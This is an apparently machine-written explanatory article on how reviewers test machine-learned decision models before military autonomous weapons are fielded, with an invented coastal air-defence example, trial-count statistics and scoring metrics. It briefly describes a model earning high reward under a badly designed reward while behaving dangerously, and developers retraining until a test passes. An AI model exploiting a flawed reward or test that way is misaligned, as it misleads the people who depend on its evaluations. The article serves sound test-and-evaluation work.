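# Human review of a machine learner's outputs and finished decision model before an autonomous system is fielded

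## The learner, its outputs and the decision model under review

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Military examples include underwater vehicles that search for mines, aircraft that patrol and air defence batteries that fire at incoming missiles. In older systems, engineers wrote the rules that connect what the machine senses to what it does. In many newer ones, a learning algorithm derived those rules from recorded examples or from trial and error. Before an armed force puts such a system into service, people can judge what the algorithm produces, examine the finished decision model, and then approve the system, restrict its use or reject it. The United States has published the fullest rules for this kind of review, most of them from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since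 September 2025).

The *learner* is the algorithm that adjusts a model from examples or from trial and error. The *decision model* is the resulting trained model, which turns what the system senses into a choice or an action. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, makes the same distinction, defining an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. An *output* is one label, recommendation or action from the model, or a sequence of them in a single run. *Fielding* means giving the system to operating forces for real use. A *reviewer* judges outputs or examines the model before fielding, while an *operator* uses the system afterwards.

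### An invented example

A hypothetical coastal defence system guards a stretch of coast near a civil air route. It has a radar, a camera, a receiver for aircraft identification signals, and a small stock of missiles. For each aircraft it detects, the system lists measurements such as speed, height, heading, distance and any identification signal. The decision model takes that list and outputs either "engage" or "hold fire". An operator watches and can halt the system, but nobody approves each shot. The makers seek approval only for the system's stated operating conditions, which are this stretch of coast, by day and night, outside heavy storms, and against known types of aircraft and drone.

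The model can make two kinds of error. A *wrongful engagement*, or false positive, is an engage output for an aircraft that the system should have left alone, such as an airliner or a returning friendly fighter. A *missed threat*, or false negative, is a hold-fire output for an aircraft that the system should have engaged. Judging the model requires both counts, because a model that always holds fire makes no wrongful engagements and one that always engages misses no threats.

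Pentagon policy has a related term, "unintended engagement". The 2012 version of its directive on autonomy in weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, applied the term to force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The term only partly overlaps with wrongful engagement. If the model outputs "engage" for an airliner and the missile misses, the output is a wrongful engagement but not an unintended engagement, because nothing was damaged.

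### From examples or reward to a decision model

A decision model of this kind is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula combines the measurements with the parameters, usually in many successive layers, to produce a score. In the coastal system, a score above a set threshold means engage. Before training, the parameters have more or less arbitrary values, so the scores are useless.

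In *supervised learning*, every training case comes with a known right answer, its label. Suppose the developers have a recorded airliner track with the label "hold fire", and the untrained model gives it a score of 0.8 on a scale where 0 means hold fire and 1 means engage. The learner measures the error, calculates for each parameter whether a small increase would enlarge or shrink that error, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that shrinks it. It then repeats this over the whole collection of tracks, many times. In symbols, with measurements xᵢ and label yᵢ for case i, and a model f with parameters θ, the learner looks for the θ that minimises

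(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of cases and L is a penalty that grows as the score departs from the label.

A learner's objective function is the quantity it minimises or maximises. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) stresses that a learner has no other guidance about what a desirable output looks like, and says testers should know which function the developers chose. In the coastal case, a penalty that weighs both errors equally treats shooting down an airliner as no worse than missing one drone. Few commanders would agree, but nothing in the training would flag the problem.

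*Reinforcement learning* trains the model on scores instead of a label for each choice. The learner runs the model through whole episodes, usually in simulation, and a scoring rule called the reward adds or deducts points. The model might face a simulated raid by twenty aircraft and choose an action for each one. At the end, the simulator adds points for attackers stopped and deducts them for buildings hit, airliners shot down and missiles wasted. The learner then adjusts the parameters so that the choices made in high-scoring raids become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation the model can face.

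Developers often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The learner then maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and about 90 per cent when γ is 0.99. In the coastal system, the lower value would favour a model that spends its missiles on the first aircraft to appear. A reviewer who overlooked the discount factor could miss the reason for such behaviour.

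Under supervised learning, the reviewer can compare outputs with their labels and count the errors of each kind. The labels need checking too, since training on a mislabelled airliner adjusts the parameters in the wrong direction. Under reinforcement learning, the reviewer can read the reward rule, watch recorded runs and compare total rewards. The Department of Defense guidebook treats the reward as the natural measure of such a model, on the grounds that any better measure would also make a better reward. That is reasonable for comparing two models with the same goal, but it does not protect against a badly chosen reward. If the designers forgot to deduct points for firing at airliners, a dangerous model can earn a high total.

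Single choices are also harder to judge here. In a simulation the reviewer knows which aircraft were hostile, but holding fire on a hostile one may be correct if it is still out of range or a worse threat is close behind. Expert intuition can also mislead. CNA (2017), an American defence research organisation, describes the 2016 go match in which AlphaGo, a program trained partly by reinforcement learning, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that an expert called "not a human move". AlphaGo won that game, but an expert grading the move by itself could easily have marked it as a blunder.

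The coastal model could come from either method. Official procedures cover reinforcement learning less fully. The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons as one use of it, but the Department of Defense manual on operational testing excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures mature.

### Why nobody can read off the rules

In hand-written control code, a reviewer can find a line such as "if the aircraft returns a valid friendly code, hold fire", ask whether it is correct and trace what happens when it applies. The finished decision model contains no such line. Whatever effect the friendly code has on the score is spread over many parameters that also help to process speed, height and the other inputs. A model that interprets camera images may have hundreds of millions of parameters.

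A reviewer learns little more by reading the learner's code. According to the UK government's *Concept information note 4 Decision making* (2024), simple code can specify the structure and training of a neural network, yet the resulting model can be so complex that it amounts to a "black box". The code determines how the parameters change, but their final values depend on the data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs. Its vision model may in fact respond to a certain shade of red and trigger a stop for any object of that colour, whatever its shape. A reviewer would not find this rule in the code or in any document, because no programmer wrote it.

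Training also involves chance. It often begins from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and the operational test manual warns that repeated training on the same inputs can give different models. An approval therefore has to apply to one particular set of parameters. If a developer reruns the same code on the same data after the review, the result may be a model that no reviewer has examined.

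Learned models differ from ordinary software in degree. The Department of Defense concedes in its autonomy guidebook that large hand-written programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full, and some learners produce models small enough to read, such as a short decision tree. But reading the parameters of the deep neural networks that process radar and camera data is not a practical way to find out what they will do.

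### Single outputs, whole runs and the finished model

Reviewers can study single outputs, whole runs of behaviour or the finished model itself, and good results at one level do not guarantee good results at another.

A single output is the model's answer for one aircraft at one moment. Reviewers can easily collect thousands of outputs by feeding recorded tracks to the model. A run covers everything the system does from the start of a raid to its end, with each choice affecting what comes next. Suppose the battery holds eight missiles, and eight cheap drones arrive ahead of two bombers. An engage output is defensible for each of the ten aircraft, so a reviewer who scored the outputs separately would give full marks, even though in the run the battery would use all its missiles on the drones and have none left for the bombers.

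Examining the finished model means looking at its structure, its parameters, its training data and the input features that change its score. This can reveal faults that correct outputs hide. If the stop signs on a test route happen to be the only red objects, the vehicle that brakes for red objects will produce correct outputs and finish every run safely. To find the fault, a reviewer has to test what the model responds to, for instance by showing it a red poster or measuring which parts of the picture change the score.

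How much reviewers can examine depends on their access to the model. Under the Department of Defense manual, test organisations work with program managers on contract terms that give access to model architectures, trained parameters and training methods. The AI guidebook describes a case where the government cannot query the model separately from the system around it. Testers can then observe only the behaviour of the complete system, and have to design trials around the known weaknesses of learned models, such as sudden changes in output after tiny changes in input.

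Another reason to examine the model itself is that every battery along the coast would carry a copy of it. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time. If one human crew misidentifies an airliner, the crew in the next battery may well identify it correctly, but copies of one model would all make the same mistake when given the same measurements. Because the copies are identical, one thorough examination also covers them all.

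### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Developers usually hold back some examples, called validation data, to guide training. As the Department of Defense describes the process, developers fix the learner's settings once the scores on those examples stop improving, then run it one last time on the training and validation data together. They then assess the final model on separate test data. The validation scores therefore come from earlier models with different parameters and are weak evidence about the model under review.

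A *frozen* model keeps its final parameters in service. Its performance can still decline if air traffic or enemy tactics change, but it is still the model the reviewers examined. Under *continuing learning*, the learner keeps adjusting the parameters in the field. The autonomy guidebook calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be hard to notice until the vehicle has to cross brown ground.

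Test results for a model of this kind describe it only as it was when tested. The guidebook also warns that common situations can crowd out the training for rare but important ones. A coastal battery might see airliners every day for two years and never an attack, which could erode its response to an attacker. The same problem can arise during the trials, so the operational test manual requires test plans to state when and how often models undergo training, including during test events. The invented coastal model is frozen at approval, and later deliberate updates raise separate legal and retesting questions.

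### Where the review sits

In the simplest order, training comes first. Engineers then look for faults and measure performance in developmental testing. Next, in operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. A legal review checks whether the state can use a new weapon lawfully. Approval and use follow.

In practice, programmes return to earlier stages. If the coastal model fires at too many airliners in developmental testing, the developers retrain it, and the earlier results then describe a model that no longer exists. The Department of Defense wants to replace the old sequence of separate stages with overlapping ones, which brings testers in earlier but makes it more important to record which version produced which result. Most of the review of outputs and of the model takes place during developmental testing, when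 changes are still fairly cheap, and the evidence from it informs later decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that senior Pentagon officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, under a directive that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days.

Reviewing a learner's outputs and decision model before fielding differs from approving an action in the field. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, distinguishes weapons by the human role at the moment of attack. With a homing munition, a person picks the target before launch and is "in the loop". With a supervised system, such as a missile defence battery, the machine selects and engages targets while a person "on the loop" can intervene. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human involvement in the attack. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous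 weapon also includes supervised systems, since it covers any that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The terms remain in dispute. Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The coastal system is supervised, but its operator may have very little time to decide. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think could become a rubber stamp. It proposes that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, but would exclude time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include the coastal battery. Reviewers have weeks to study thousands of cases, including ones that no operator will ever meet, but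 the operator may know things about a particular day that no reviewer could have known, such as that an airliner with a failed transponder has just turned towards the coast.

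## Setting the pass standard and the number of trials

Reviewers need to agree on what counts as a pass before they see any results. If the coastal model gives an engage output for three airliners in 4,000 recorded tracks, a team without a written standard can argue that three is tolerable, or that one of the tracks was too odd to count. The standard must also be checkable. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned components. It therefore wants testers to confirm that each requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test programme could check it. Since reviewers will see only a sample of what the model can do, the standard has to include the sample size.

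### Conditions, failures and the threshold

The stated operating conditions must be precise enough for testers to tell which test cases fall within them. "Outside heavy storms" is too vague for the coastal system unless the document gives a wind speed or a rain rate. The document should also give the expected mix of conditions, because a failure rate is an average over that mix. Suppose the model gives engage outputs for 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft by day and 1 in 200 by night. With nine daytime aircraft for every one at night, the overall rate is about 1 in 1,700, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. With equal numbers by day and night, the rate is about 1 in 390, which exceeds the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary software, noting that the reliability of one operating system differs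 greatly from site to site. If performance at night matters in its own right, it needs a separate limit and separate trials.

The next step is to define a failure. Requirements can take several forms, such as failures per hour, failures per demand or the chance of finishing a mission without a failure. Failures per demand suit the coastal model, with each aircraft as one demand. The model may produce a new output several times a second while an airliner crosses its sector, and a single engage output during the crossing makes that trial a failure. An engage output should count even if the operator cancels it, because otherwise the score would depend on how alert the operator was that day.

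Some failures are also worse than others. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, as described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), rates hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability: roughly, how bad the outcome would be, how often the situation arises and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. An engage output for an airliner would rate high on severity and, near an air route, on exposure. The same output for a returning friendly drone might destroy only the drone. Reviewers can set a separate limit for each kind of failure. With a single accuracy figure, thousands of easy successes on ordinary traffic could outweigh a few disasters.

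The threshold should depend on how the system is expected to be used. If 100 civil aircraft pass each day and the system is always on, a limit of 1 in 1,000 permits an engage output for a civil aircraft every ten days on average. The limit could be looser for a system that commanders switch on only after diverting civil traffic. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection against the system's own faults competes with protection against the enemy. The authority that will answer for the system should decide that trade-off, because a developer who decides it alone, by choosing the penalties used in training, in effect sets the pass standard.

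### Who reviews, and with what access

Developers know the model best and have the most to gain from a pass. In American defence programmes, the later tests are carried out by separate government organisations, which are independent but can lack information. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), companies hold training and test data that the Pentagon may have no right to access, and the Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data that it cannot share with them.

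The contract should specify access to the developer's data, because a company has little reason to hand them over after signing a contract that doesn't mention them. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing lets the contract cover the training and validation data, the developer's computing environment and the documents supporting its safety claims, as well as the architectures, trained parameters and training methods. The aim is to get enough detail to check the developer's performance figures. The program manager must also secure the associated data rights, and the test team must include experts in AI or autonomy.

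All this depends on testers joining the programme early. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not require programmes to involve testers early. GAO recommended that testers contribute to acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed and, as of March 2026, planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year.

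### The four data sets

The Pentagon manual divides a programme's data into four sets. Developers fit the model's parameters to the *training* set, which may mix real and synthetic examples, and tune the learner's settings on the *validation* set, which comes from the same population. After training ends, developers and testers use a shared *test* set to find out what the finished model can and cannot do, so that both measure it in the same way. Only the testers hold the *independent test* set. It shares no examples with the other three and should represent operational use, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include some cases unlike the training data.

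Testers withhold this last set because any data that developers can see will influence the model, even when everyone is honest. If a team compares thirty versions on the shared test set and submits the one with the best score, part of that score is luck with those particular tracks. The withheld tracks are a new sample, so that luck does not carry over. To keep the withheld tracks separate from the data developers can see, the program manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build, maintain and reserve the test data.

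The independent set can closely resemble the training set even when a rule bans shared examples. A scheduled airliner flies almost the same path every morning, so if Monday's track is in the training set and Tuesday's is in the independent set, the test is barely independent. Testers can reduce the problem by splitting the data by route or by month.

The independent set also needs both representative cases, to show how often the model will fail in use, and unusual cases, to show how it copes with change. A batch with many unusual cases will produce more failures than normal service would, so testers should count the two groups separately and apply the failure-rate calculation below only to the representative one. Under the manual, the set should also grow over time, and the test plans should include that growth.

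The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include two short documents, a *data card* and a *model card*. The data card describes where a data set came from, how people collected and labelled it, what it is for and which decisions about it could affect performance. The model card gives the model's intended uses, its limitations, its measured performance under various conditions and how the evaluators measured it. For the coastal model, the data card might show that every night-time drone track came from a simulator, and the model card might give the rate of missed threats at night. The reviewers would then know to treat that rate with suspicion and to collect real night tracks for the independent set. If the developer wrote the cards, the reviewers would also need to check what they say.

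### How many trials without a failure

The simplest pass rule is a fixed number of trials with no failure allowed. Let *p* be the limit on the failure rate. A model whose true rate is exactly *p* gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewers want this probability to be no more than some small number *a*, so that a model at the limit, or worse, will rarely pass:

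(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For the coastal model, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on wrongful engagements and 95 per cent confidence give *p* = 0.001 and *a* = 0.05. The formula gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 clean trials. Each trial must use an aircraft that the system should leave alone, because the model can't make this error on a hostile one. Missed threats need a separate set of trials with hostile aircraft. At 95 per cent confidence and with small limits, dividing three by the limit gives a good approximation of the number of clean trials needed.

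*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same rule in ISO 21448, a civilian safety standard for road vehicles. The required driving distance is −ln(*a*) divided by the acceptable rate of hazardous events, and the system fails the test if even one hazardous event occurs within that distance.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. It does not mean that a model with a clean run has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be good enough before the trials.

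The rule can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A plan that allows one failure would reject it less often, but requires more trials. The chance of at most one failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which for a model at the limit falls to 5 per cent at about 4,740 trials. The good model would pass that longer test about 92 per cent of the time.

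| Limit on wrongful engagements | What the limit permits with 100 civil aircraft a day | Trials needed, no failure allowed | Trials needed, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | one a day | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | one every 10 days | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 100,000 | one every 1,000 days | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

The reviewers have to choose between the two plans in advance. Suppose a team starts on the 2,995-trial plan but, if it sees one failure, extends the test to 4,740 trials and passes the model if there are no more. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would have about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, although the stated confidence would still be 95 per cent.

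### What the calculation assumes

The arithmetic holds only if the model does not change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software.

The trials also have to be independent. A frozen model will normally give the same answer each time it receives the same track, so replaying one track a thousand times amounts to one trial. The randomness comes from which aircraft turn up. Salako and Muhammad caution that successive outputs are often connected and that independence is at best approximate. If 2,995 tracks came from sixty scheduled flights over about fifty days, they might contain little more information than sixty separate trials.

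Finally, the trials have to resemble use, with the same mix of aircraft, weather and times of day. Field conditions often depart from that mix, a problem that belongs under novel situations. In scenario-based testing, testers depart from it deliberately by picking difficult cases, such as an airliner with a dead transponder in fog, because these expose faults sooner than routine traffic does. To estimate the failure rate in service from hand-picked cases, testers also need to know how often each case occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the method still lacks a sound rule for when to stop, and finds that neither scenarios nor accumulated mileage is always the better approach. For the coastal model, it makes sense to use scenarios to find faults and representative tracks to estimate the failure rate.

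### Repeated attempts

Developers rarely submit only one model. The Pentagon manual allows them to repeat the training phase until the model reaches its required performance. This is sensible engineering, but it makes a pass rule designed for a single attempt less reliable.

Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the coastal model, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and puts each through its own test of 2,995 trials. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures and so passing. The chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. If the reviewers see only the successful version, their 95 per cent confidence in it will be unjustified.

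Repeated attempts mainly let through models near the limit. A version that fails 1 time in 500 has only about a 0.25 per cent chance of a clean run, and the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is about 5 per cent. However, a developer with an automated pipeline could make hundreds of attempts, which would raise that chance.

Reviewers can correct for repeated attempts by counting them and tightening the test. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5 per cent across 20 attempts, they can allow each attempt a 0.25 per cent chance, which takes 5,989 clean trials per version, about double the original number. Fewer trials are needed if developers compare versions on the shared test set and the testers open the independent set only for the final candidate. If that candidate fails, the testers need fresh tracks for the next one, because once they have told the developer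 which aircraft the model got wrong, the developer can use those errors to train the next version.

A retrained model also needs a new test because retraining can make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix may add a new fault, with no upper bound on the harm, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. They were writing about ordinary programs, where an engineer may change a few lines. Retraining can alter every parameter in a neural network, so there is even less reason to assume that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

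### Why very rare failures are out of reach

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aviation software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. This corresponds to a mean time between failures of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

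As engineers remove faults from a program, failures become rarer, and a statistical model fitted to the debugging record can predict the failure rate of the latest version. Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating in this way. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an experimental program and found that the predicted failure rate would meet the requirement only after engineers removed 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

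Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by considering an observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing. On their assumptions, the observer should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to justify a median of a billion hours to the next failure.

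The best-known application of the zero-failure formula is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could show that their rates are acceptable. The difficulty comes from the rarity of deaths and would be the same for a system with no learned parts.

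Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second to test each one, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The coastal battery's model makes one main decision per aircraft, and a computer could probably replay 300,000 tracks in a few days, but recording them would take much longer. At 100 civil aircraft a day, 2,995 tracks take a month to collect and 300,000 take more than eight years. Collecting enough tracks to test a limit of 1 in 10 million would take over 800 years.

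Simulated tracks would fill the gap quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether it judges the answers correctly. For example, if a simulator gives every airliner a working transponder, the system could pass 300,000 trials without ever being tested on an airliner that lacks one. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

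### Whether earlier evidence can reduce the number

The zero-failure rule does not take into account what reviewers knew before the trials began. Bayesian methods do, by starting with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. However, few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the trials produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the initial probabilities they choose.

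Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for less. The assessor names an engineering goal ε, stricter than the limit *p*, and a prior confidence θ that the model already meets the goal. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, adopts whichever of them leaves the least confidence after the trials. If all *n* trials are clean, the least favourable belief puts probability θ on a failure rate exactly at the goal and the remainder on a rate just above the limit. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is then

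θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the coastal model, the limit stays at 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. With a prior confidence of 90 per cent, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence after about 830 clean trials, well under a third of the 2,995 that the zero-failure rule requires. With a prior confidence of 10 per cent, it takes about 5,710. The break-even point is near 56 per cent, and an assessor with lower prior confidence needs more than 2,995 trials. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driving, with a goal 100 times safer than human drivers. The 275 million miles fell to 69 million with strong prior confidence and rose to 476 million with weak prior confidence.

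The reduction in trials is justified only if the assessor has good grounds for the initial 90 per cent confidence. Under the zero-failure rule, 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 23,000 trials without a failure, so a modest amount of earlier testing could not have provided it, and the assessor needs other kinds of evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems without any learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The coastal battery, for example, might have a hand-written rule that blocks the missiles whenever an aircraft returns a valid civil identification code. Such a rule could justify strong confidence about ordinary airliners, but none about an airliner whose transponder has failed. Salako and Muhammad add independent test results, robustness studies, experience with comparable systems and structured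 interviews with experts.

A developer's good track record is limited evidence that its next system will meet its target. If the last five systems all met theirs and nothing else is known, by the calculation in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, the next has a six in seven chance of doing so, assuming it resembles the old ones. They also found that an observer who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown how to justify strong enough prior beliefs for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Their method also cannot support any claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the test. It is more useful for moderate limits such as 1 in 1,000, provided the assessor records the prior confidence and the reasons for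 it before the trials.

Under this method, a failure during the trials greatly increases the number of trials required. The calculation must also assume a floor below which the failure rate cannot lie, and hardly anyone could say which floor is right. A sceptic can then argue that any model good enough to meet the goal would be almost perfect and would hardly ever fail, so even one failure is strong evidence of a bad model. For the coastal model with 90 per cent prior confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660 if the floor is 1 in a million, and to about 28,400 if it is the 1 in 10¹⁵ that Zhao and colleagues assumed for cars.

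Salako and Muhammad extended the method to separate the two kinds of error. They found that an assessor who sets a floor only for the total error rate loses all confidence after one failure of a known type, and no number of later successes restores it. The sceptic can always suppose that a good model would never make that particular error. If the assessor sets a floor for each type, the required number of further trials is finite. It is also finite for an assessor who records a failure without its type, who may therefore end up more confident despite having less information. Salako and Muhammad warn that this confidence can be dangerously optimistic. From the first trial, test logs for the coastal model should therefore record wrongful engagements and missed threats separately.

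Sometimes no practical number of trials can show that the system meets the limit, even when earlier evidence is fairly counted. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper describes options for the responsible authority, which can field the system while openly acknowledging limited confidence, refuse it, or set a less demanding requirement for its early service and defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk. For the coastal battery, the authority could also narrow the conditions of use, for instance by allowing automatic fire only while the nearby air route is closed. Far fewer harmless aircraft would then be at risk from a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a month of recorded tracks might be enough to test for that rate.

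## Scoring the learner's outputs

Once the pass standard is set, reviewers have to decide which outputs count as failures. For the coastal model, they mostly count errors, because each aircraft was either hostile or harmless. A learner that writes plans for air strikes is harder to score because several plans may be sound, and experts have to judge their quality. Reviewers work in much the same order in both cases.

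### From test case to verdict

Reviewers begin by choosing cases from the independent test set. They need to score hold-fire outputs as well as engage outputs, or they will never find a missed threat.

Next, the reviewers establish the right answer for each case before anyone sees the model's output. Their evidence should come from outside the model's inputs. For a recorded airliner, it could be the flight plan and the air traffic control log. Recordings seldom include hostile aircraft, so the evidence for a hostile label may be the script of an exercise in which a friendly pilot flew an attack. Two people label each track separately and list the tracks they can't settle. Dropping those tracks without reporting it would make the test easier, because tracks that are hard for people to label may well be hard for the model too.

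Someone outside the review then hides the source of each output. If a batch mixes outputs from an old model, a new model and a human crew, that person removes the names, puts everything into one format and shuffles the order.

The reviewers score each output against the written definition of a failure, which should also cover cases where the model produces nothing. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests in which AI systems apply written rules to cases. One test's official scorer excluded questions with missing answers from the total. Suppose the coastal model outputs "engage" for 90 of 100 hostile aircraft, "hold fire" for five and nothing for the other five. That method would give a score of 90 out of 95. The battery does not fire when the model produces no output, so the correct score is 90 out of 100.

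When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide without knowing who gave which verdict. The original verdicts should stay on file, because frequent disagreements suggest that the definition of a failure is unclear.

Reviewers sort the errors by type and condition. Suppose the model detects 95 of 100 hostile aircraft, including 79 of the 80 that flew by day but only 16 of the 20 that flew at night, a rate of 80 per cent. Twenty tracks give only a rough estimate, and a team that divides its results in thirty ways will find a group that looks bad by chance. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to collect more tracks of that kind.

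### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

A true positive is an engage output for a hostile aircraft, and a true negative is a hold-fire output for a harmless one. With the two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives, they make up the four possible outcomes. Three ratios summarise them:

recall = true positives / all hostile aircraft

false-alarm rate = false positives / all harmless aircraft

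precision = true positives / all engage outputs

If the coastal model has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, its precision still depends on the mix of aircraft in the test.

| | Equal numbers | Mostly harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless aircraft | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True positives | 950 | 95 |
| False positives | 10 | 100 |
| Precision | 99% | 49% |
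| Accuracy (share of all outputs that are correct) | 97% | 99% |

The model is identical in both columns. In the second, however, harmless aircraft outnumber hostile ones by a hundred to one, so even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces more wrongful engagements than correct ones. If *h* is the share of aircraft that are hostile, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

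In a quiet period with one hostile aircraft in 10,000, precision would fall below 1 per cent. A developer's figure of 99 per cent precision from a balanced test set may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to precision on the coast. Reviewers should recalculate precision for the mix of hostile and other aircraft in the stated operating conditions.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. The model in the second column gives 9,995 correct outputs out of 10,100, while a model that always holds fire would give 10,000. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems has a similar example, a terrorism predictor that never predicts an attack and is almost always right. The guidebook also cautions against scores that combine precision and recall, such as F1, their harmonic mean. F1 is about 0.64 in the second column. A model with 95 per cent precision and 49 per cent recall, the reverse of the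 figures there, would have the same F1 but miss about half the attackers.

Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the model's score threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 85 per cent. In the mostly harmless traffic, the model would then make 85 correct engagements and 10 wrongful ones, for a precision of 89 per cent, but it would miss ten more threats. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, so commanders can see the available trades. They should choose a threshold before the final test, because picking the best-looking one afterwards would make the model seem better than it is.

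### Judging quality without an answer key

Reviewers can assess parts of a strike plan with checkable questions, such as whether each aircraft has enough fuel to return and whether the weapon's sensor works in the forecast weather. A plan that fails any of these checks fails outright. Whether a plan takes unnecessary risks is a matter of judgement, so reviewers can rate it on a short scale with a written description of each mark, or compare two plans and pick the one they would rather carry out.

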